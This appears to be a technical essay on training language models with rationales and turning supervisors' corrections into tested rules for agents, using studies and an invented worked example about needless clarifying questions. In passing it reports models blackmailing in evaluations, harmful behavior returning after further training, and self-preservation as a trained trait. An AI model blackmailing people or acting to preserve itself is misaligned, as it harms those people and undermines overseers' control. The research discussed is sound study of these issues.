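Training on reasons that another model has written can damage a model's other abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested a version of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained on explanations by a Claude model. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 46%, compared with about 70% for the original model. In similar training runs, accuracy fell partly because models failed to give a final answer.

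When Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions made up 23% of the training examples from the start, accuracy stayed at 68.7% and harmful behavior stayed low. Adding those answers after the other training restored accuracy, but much of the harmful behavior came back.

In the smaller experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, the damage seemed greater when the explanations were less like the student model's own writing. When the student rewrote the explanations, it kept more of its accuracy but learned the intended trait less strongly. People's rationales may also be unlike a model's own writing, though this study did not test them. A supervisor could have the agent restate a norm in its own words, but should then check the new version, because a small change in wording could drop a condition.

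Good behavior can also fade. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of Li and colleagues' models on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, this undid 88% of the improvement in the model trained only on examples and 39% in the one trained on the documents first. They ran this comparison only once, but it suggests that teaching reasons in advance can make an improvement more durable.

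### When rationales lowered performance

Training on reasons does not help with every task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, including math, judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. One version learned to answer directly and the other to write a rationale first. GPT-3.5 wrote the training rationales, and the team kept only those that led to the right answer. Writing a rationale first raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four math datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Both models are long out of date, but the team found the same mixed pattern with several other models, including when stronger ones wrote the rationales.

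To test whether the harm came from the rationales' content or their length, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with an equally long string of meaningless placeholders. Accuracy returned to about the level reached by training on answers alone, so the content caused the harm. These placeholders had little effect on accuracy, but a neutral sentence had a large effect on boxing, so each study of training on reasons needs its own control.

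The team also examined 100 questions that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the other version got right. In 75, the model's reasoning was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it only repeated the question. Just two answers contradicted the reasoning before them. So most of these errors occurred because the model followed a poor rationale it had written. CAFT avoids this problem because its students do not write critiques while they work.

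Earlier research used rationales from people, usually in the form of highlighted words. An annotator labels a text and marks the words that justify the label, and developers train a classifier to rely on those words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, asked whether the highlighted words were enough for a model to reach the same prediction. Their measure compares the model's confidence in its prediction when it sees the full text with its confidence when it sees only the highlights:

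sufficiency = 1 − (confidence with full text − confidence with highlights only)

The score is 1 if the model is at least as confident with only the highlights as with the full text. Human rationales often scored lower. In one example, the model had to check whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator had not highlighted the album's title, and the score was 0.005. A person reading the highlights would probably fill in the title without noticing. A low score can also be due to the model. In another example, the annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other. Those words are enough to show that the sentences conflict, but the model had not learned this, and the score was 0.002.

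Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found in *What to Learn, and How* that some human rationales mislead a model. On a reading comprehension test, showing the model only the sentences people had highlighted raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%. But it answered wrongly when shown 26% of the rationales, and in about a quarter of those cases, or about 7% of all rationales, it would have been right with the full text.

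Training only on the rationales that led the model to the right answer made no difference on one dataset and lowered accuracy on the other two, possibly because it left less training data. Penalizing the model more for missing highlighted words than for including extra ones worked better. On the reading test, this penalty and two other changes raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.2%, whereas simply training the model to copy the highlights had lowered it to 67.0%. Leaving out relevant words hurt accuracy more than including irrelevant ones, which is one more reason to ask correctors for exceptions instead of accepting the shortest possible norm.

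Results from this line of work are mixed. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested four small models on six datasets. Human highlights could help a model classify texts on new topics, but the effect varied with the task and the model. A rationale's sufficiency score, which measures whether it contains enough information for the model to reach its answer, did not predict whether it would be useful in training. A team therefore cannot use that score alone to choose which rationales to train on.

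### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Training on reasons may help a model behave better, state the reason, or act on it, and it can do one of these without the others. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained to fix errors in computer-checked proofs. When the training also included explaining the errors, the model's own repairs became slightly less accurate. But its explanations became more useful to another model, DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of the proofs with them and only 4% with explanations from the untrained Qwen.

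| Experiment | Did behavior improve? | Can the model state the reason? | Does it act on the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques (Zeng and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ethical explanations (Kutasov and colleagues) | Yes | Shown in sample responses | Possible, but other differences could explain the result |
| Documents about Claude's constitution (Kutasov and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Some correlational evidence |
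| Boxed answers (De la Fuente and Conmy) | The behavior spread as intended | Yes, as a fixed sentence | Yes, in a very simple task |
| Cheese preferences (Li and colleagues) | The preferences spread as intended | Not tested | Partly: its preferences followed the reason |
| Proof repair (*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*) | No, slightly worse | Yes | Not tested |

CAFT supports only the first conclusion. Its students learned to write critiques, but Zeng and colleagues measured whether they completed tasks, not whether they could still explain a mistake. The team also let the critic watch and correct the students as they worked. On WebShop, it stepped in 2.7 to 3.7 times per task with the trained students and 4.8 to 6.0 times with the untrained ones. However, the trained students completed fewer of these supervised tasks, so their remaining mistakes may have been harder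 to catch or repair. A drop in corrections alone doesn't show that an agent has become safer to leave unsupervised.

To study the effect of documents about Claude's constitution, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. The team concludes that these models had partly absorbed the content and not just memorized it. But the mixtures also differed in size, and more training could improve recall and behavior separately. The models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently learn what it is supposed to believe without giving that as its own view.

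The boxing experiment tested more directly whether a model acts on what it states. In one version, the researchers excluded the boxed answers from what the model was learning to write, but it still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside math. Starting a response with the sentence about boxing also made a box more likely. The researchers' explanation is that the model writes the sentence and then continues in a way that agrees with it. This supports the third conclusion for a rule that takes one step to apply, but it provides little evidence about ethical judgment.

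The cheese experiment is stronger in another respect, because changing only the reason changed the model's preferences in areas the examples did not cover. However, the experiment mostly measured which items and opinions the model endorsed, and a model might endorse affordable things without weighing cost when it acts. A comment on the forum post *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* makes a related distinction between two things that may affect how a model generalizes: what it writes on the way to an answer, and whatever causes it to write those words. Evidence that the first has an effect is not automatically evidence that the second does.

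A team could use Sam's draft to test all three conclusions. They would train copies of an agent on the same corrected actions, all from requests that only one draft fits. One copy would also learn the norm "ask only if several items fit", another would learn "never ask about drafts", and a third would learn norms drawn at random from unrelated corrections. For comparison, a fourth copy would learn from the corrected actions alone, which is how Zavattari and colleagues trained models to stop asking needless questions.

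If the agent asks fewer needless questions on new requests, its behavior has improved. Asking each copy for its rule tests whether it can state the reason. The team could test whether it acts on the reason by giving it a workspace with two drafts for Sam, where the first norm calls for a question and the second forbids one. Copies that act on their reasons should behave differently here. If they do, the team could run the test again while preventing them from writing their norm before they act. If the difference disappears, the agent needs the written sentence. If it remains, it would have to come from something else that training changed in the model.

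## Turning a batch of rationales into a tested rule

A team should test a stated norm before training a model on it or adding it to an agent's instructions. This section follows one example batch of corrections through such a test. The figures are invented, except those attributed to a named study.

Over a month, supervisors override sixty unnecessary questions from the agent, such as the one about Sam's draft. Each time, they fill in the form's separate fields for the fault, the norm, exceptions, the cause and what would change their mind.

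### Sorting the sixty rationales

People do not always use the fields as intended. For example, someone might write "It should have seen there was only one" under either the norm or the cause. Two readers therefore independently label each rationale by what it mainly states.

| | Reader B: norm | Reader B: cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: norm | 24 | 9 |
| Reader A: cause | 6 | 21 |

The readers agree on 45 of 60 forms, or 75%, but they would have agreed on some by luck. Reader A chose "norm" for 55% of the forms and reader B for 50%. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "norm" for 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of the forms and on "cause" for 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%, which makes 50%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the readers covered:

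κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

With only sixty forms, the 95% interval around this value runs from about 0.28 to 0.72. That is too wide to support a claim about how often supervisors give norms rather than causes, but it is good enough for deciding who reads a form next, since putting a form in the wrong pile does little harm.

The two readers reread the fifteen forms they labeled differently. Eleven contain both a norm and a diagnosis, so the readers divide each into two statements. Dropping these forms would remove the rationales that combine the two, and a majority vote would hide half of what they contain. Neither reader can interpret the other four, so the team returns them to the people who wrote them. The team keeps the original kappa of 0.5 as its measure of agreement, because a kappa computed after the readers have talked would mostly reflect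 their discussion. For the next batch, it adds a "both" label.

This leaves 35 norms and 32 causes.

### From stated norms to two draft rules

Three of the 35 norms apply to a single occasion, such as "just ship it, I'm about to board". *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules. The system first separates one-time requests from lasting ones. "Be detailed this time" changes only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" revises the stored rule. If the system cannot work out what the user wants or how far the request extends, it creates no rule.

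Of the other 32 norms, 18 amount to "do not ask unnecessary questions" and 14 to "ask only if two or more items fit the request". The first may be more common only because it is quicker to write.

A correction that says more than "no" can still leave out when it applies. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, studied a simulated learner that acts on colored shapes while a teacher corrects it. If the teacher says "no, do it quickly" about a red square, the rule might concern red things, squares or only red squares. The learner keeps all three and updates them with each later case:

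belief in a rule = cases for ÷ (cases for + cases against)

A rule with six cases for it and two against has a belief value of 0.75. A slow action that the teacher accepts on another red object counts against the rule about red things.

The same method can determine whether a supervisor's "just ship it" refers to the single matching draft or to the urgency of the request. But the simulated teacher always told the truth and corrected every mistake. A supervisor who doesn't object to a question may agree with it or be too busy to respond, so silence should count as weaker evidence.

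Another approach is to have the corrector name the conditions under which a correction applies. In *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), 13 people repaired a bot that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The user chose a better action, a goal and the features of the situation that mattered, such as how close an enemy was. The bot practiced in a small environment built from that description, then applied the new behavior wherever the chosen features had the same values, so the user's reason set the scope of the repair. A user who names too few features can change the bot's behavior in situations they never considered.

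### Testing on cases the rules have not seen

All sixty corrections concern needless questions, so the team can draft a rule from them but needs other cases to test how the rule works when the agent should ask. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that similarly writes new rules using users' corrections and other training examples, then uses held-out examples to decide whether to accept them.

The team writes 100 new twin pairs. Each pair places the same request in two workspaces, one with a single item that matches the request and one with two. The agent must be able to search the workspace during the test, because it may not discover an ambiguity until it starts work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed important information from database tasks and measured the share of these gaps that an agent asked about. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share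 was 61% when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

The team runs all 200 requests without a rule and then with each draft. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Instruction | Needless questions on 100 clear requests | Missing questions on 100 ambiguous requests | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% (52–71%) | 8% (4–15%) | 70 |
| "Do not ask unnecessary questions" | 9% (5–16%) | 31% (23–41%) | 40 |
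| "Ask only if two or more items fit the request" | 30% (22–40%) | 10% (6–17%) | 40 |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

center = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 needless questions in 100, the center is 10.5% and the half-width is 5.7 points, so the range is about 5% to 16%. This formula gives a sensible range even when the observed rate is zero, unlike the simpler method of adding and subtracting a margin around *p*.

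The first rule stops most needless questions but also many that the agent should ask. The second stops about half of the needless questions and has no clear effect on the necessary ones. Because the team tests every instruction on the same workspaces, it can also check which cases changed. Under the second rule, the agent stops asking in five ambiguous cases and starts asking in three. Chance could easily produce that difference, but a small real increase in missing questions is still possible.

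A conditional rule won't necessarily work this well. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, since superseded, on paired data-science tasks. One instruction allowed the agent to ask a question, while the other told it to ask only when it could not solve the task from the prompt and the data, and warned that needless questions would count against it.

In one set of tasks, the ambiguous version had two columns the agent might have to predict. The stricter instruction cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's needless questions from 51% to 0% and its needed ones only from 98% to 94%. GPT-5.4's needless questions fell from 65% to 4%, but its needed ones fell from 94% to 33%. In the other set, the ambiguous version left out how the submission would be scored. There, GPT-5.4 went from always asking when it should to never asking. The warning may have caused part of the fall.

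The missing scoring rule may also have been harder to notice than a second column. When nobody invited questions, the agents acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes in 46 to 89% of runs with two candidate columns, but in at most 9% of runs without a scoring rule. "Ask only if two or more items fit" relies on the agent having items to count, so it may work better for drafts than for missing information.

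### Why one total is not enough

Both draft rules produce 40 errors in 200 requests, so a team that looked only at the total would call them equal. A more elaborate score does not necessarily help. Stoisser and colleagues combine the share of ambiguous requests on which the agent asks, *A*, with the share of clear requests on which it refrains, *R*:

score = 2*AR* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

The invented rules score 0.78 and 0.79. In the real experiment with two columns, GPT-5.4 asked too much under the permissive instruction and too little under the strict one, but its scores were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.49 respectively.

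The choice between the rules depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On the 200 test requests, the first rule prevents 53 needless questions but makes the agent skip 23 that it should have asked. If skipping a needed question does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as asking a needless one, the agent would be better off without that rule.

The choice between the rules also depends on how often requests are ambiguous. Half of the test requests are ambiguous, but suppose that in daily use only 100 in every 1,000 are. The agent would then ask 81 needless questions and miss 31 necessary ones under the first rule, compared with 270 and 10 under the second. The second rule therefore adds 189 needless questions to prevent 21 missing ones, or nine for each one prevented. That is worthwhile if the agent sends contracts that can't be recalled, but probably not if it renames folders. The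 team can make this calculation only if it has kept the two error rates separate.

### Treating stated causes as hypotheses

The 32 stated causes need different tests. For each cause, the team writes down what should happen if it is true, then looks for the easiest observation that could prove it wrong.

| Stated cause | Number of forms | Prediction | Cheapest test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
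| "It thought there were two drafts" | 14 | The agent asks more often when its input contains something that looks like a second draft. | Remove any look-alikes and rerun. If it asks just as often, they were not what prompted the question. |
| "It's been told to confirm everything" | 9 | The standing instructions contain such a line. | Read them. If there is no such line, the claim is false. |
| "It never looked in the workspace" | 6 | The trajectory shows no search before the question. | Read the trajectory. A search that listed the draft refutes the claim. |
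| "It's too timid" | 3 | None yet. | Ask the corrector to name a request on which a timid agent would behave differently. |

The team reads the trajectories before rerunning the agent because reading takes minutes. They check each form separately, since the same sentence may be true of one run and false of another. In four of the six runs where the agent supposedly "never looked", the trajectory shows a search that returned the draft.

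A cause that passes its quick test is still unproven. For example, the standing instructions may contain a line about confirming everything, but the agent might have asked without it. The next test is to delete the line and rerun the request. Rerunning the request without look-alikes also cannot rule out that the model represented a second draft that was never in its input, which would take a test of the model's internals to check.

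Sometimes one reason is consistent with several different faults in the agent. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who rejects an agent's advice to go running "because it is raining". The agent may not have detected the rain, or it may not know that the user would rather not run in the rain, or that doing so is out of the question.

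They propose a dialogue to find out which. The agent states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind its advice, and the user picks the part that is wrong. If that part follows from facts the agent treats as certain, the agent shows those facts so the user can remove the false one. If that part is an assumption, the agent asks what it should have assumed instead. The agent then looks for a preference or a missing condition that kept it from assuming that, and the user corrects the problem.

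"Because there was only one draft" can also point to several faults. However, Wolff and colleagues had not yet tested the dialogue with users, and they designed it for an agent that reasons with explicit logical rules. That agent's explanations come from the steps that led to its advice. A language model's explanations are not guaranteed to, so a team should borrow the order of the questions and get the answers from the trajectory, the instructions and reruns.

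### Exceptions and rules that reach too far

The second rule did better at preserving needed questions, but the twin pairs contained only workspaces with one or two matches. If no draft fits, "ask only if two or more items fit the request" forbids the question the agent most needs to ask. The rule also forbids asking when the only match is an old version, although several supervisors wrote in the exceptions field that the agent should ask in that case.

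The rule "Ask unless exactly one current item fits the request" covers every case, so the team doesn't need to add two exceptions. To test it, the team writes new pairs that include empty workspaces and outdated drafts. It can't reuse the first 100 pairs, because they don't contain these cases and the team has already used them to choose between rules.

A rule can also cause harm when an agent applies it outside the area where people tested it. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that learned rules for calculating values from clinical trial data. The researchers simulated corrections by supplying the right answers to 299 questions, then tested the system on 1,201 others. Accuracy on individual values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy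 on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had not simply memorized answers.

But for 17 questions about one class of drugs, the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighboring group of questions. Its F1, a score that combines missed and wrong answers, fell from 100% to 5.9%. Such a failure barely changes an average over 1,201 questions. So the team with the sixty corrections should report its results separately for drafts, calendar entries and payments before it applies a rule about drafts to all of them.

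### When correctors disagree

Some conflicts are about facts. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a Microsoft project where engineers turned accepted code-review comments into standing rules for coding agents. One rule required the agent to dispose of every object of a certain type after use. Another prohibited it from disposing of network clients from a shared factory, even though these clients were of that type. The team looked up how the software framework behaves and narrowed the first rule.

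Other conflicts are about what people want, and no manual will settle them. Suppose one supervisor writes "always ask before anything goes to a client", while most of the others want questions only when it's unclear which item to send. Averaging the two would produce a rule that nobody asked for. The team should first find a case on which they differ, such as a client document with only one current draft, and show it to both sides. The first supervisor may say that the agent should send it without asking, in which case the rule as written was too broad. If not, the team can limit each rule to the requests or projects of the supervisors who want it. If everyone shares one agent and one outbox, someone responsible for the work has to choose, and the record should show who chose and what the other side wanted.

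Zhou and colleagues limit conflicts by storing each rule with its scope, conditions, exceptions and the user's own words. A new correction can revise an existing rule, but the system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. The user's requests in the current task take precedence over the stored rules.

### Going back to the corrector

The correctors in this example were annoyed by needless questions, so the team should ask them only what the trajectory and the instructions can't answer. It has good reason to ask when it can't interpret a rationale, when two people's norms conflict, or when two candidate rules agree on every past correction but differ on a realistic new case.

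Presenting the new case is also the best way to ask people which rule they meant. Asking "Did you mean all drafts or only current ones?" invites them to make up a general policy on the spot. They can answer "There is one draft for Sam, dated last year. Should the agent ship it or ask?" in a few seconds, and their answer distinguishes the second draft rule from its amended version. The team should not mention which answer would support which rule.

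Correctors also need a way to give feedback after the rule is in use, because an agent with a rule may stop asking the questions that would have exposed the rule's mistakes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user called Kate. The agent asks which drink she likes, stores "Coke", and serves Coke on a day when she is sleepy and wants tea. It learns this exception, but later her taste changes to coffee. Both times the agent acts on its memory without asking, because it detects no uncertainty.

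The paper includes a proof that if preferences change and the agent never receives feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If feedback reveals the right action and the agent updates after its first mistake following each change, it makes at most about one mistake per change. So somebody should regularly check a sample of Sam's drafts that the agent shipped without asking.

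### Keeping a rule in force

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) reviews methods that let agents learn from written lessons and finds that much more effort has gone into extracting rules than into managing them afterwards. Some methods keep every lesson without ever checking whether it helped.

Counting repeated errors is not enough to test a rule. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of error after adding rules against them and saw none recur in 74 "session-exposures". They counted every later session for each rule, including sessions spent investigating incidents, where the agent may have had no opportunity to make the error. They also had no comparison without the rules. Even if all 74 had been real opportunities, the true error rate could be as high as about 5% by Wilson's formula.

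Agents also fail to follow rules they have been given. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on coding tasks with 29 checks based on one user's past corrections. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules and 55.0% with all the rules in their instructions. Showing them only the relevant rules gave about the same result, 54.0%. When software also checked the agent's work against each rule, the figure rose to 70.1%.

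In later tests with simulated users, the full system broke users' preferences less often than the alternatives in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but its violation rates still ranged from 12.6% to 68.8%. So if the agent keeps asking needless questions after the team adds its rule, the rule may be sound but the agent may not be following it.

A check can be wrong, so the system tests each one before using it. It writes three to nine examples in which the agent follows the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule does not cover. A separate model call labels the examples without access to the intended answers. The system activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. If it cannot produce a reliable check for a clear rule, it keeps the rule as guidance.

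For the rule about drafts, software could count the current matches and check that number against whether the agent asked. The team should store this check and the twin pairs with the rule, the original rationales and the date. The team will need the pairs again when it changes models, because the same instruction can affect two models very differently.
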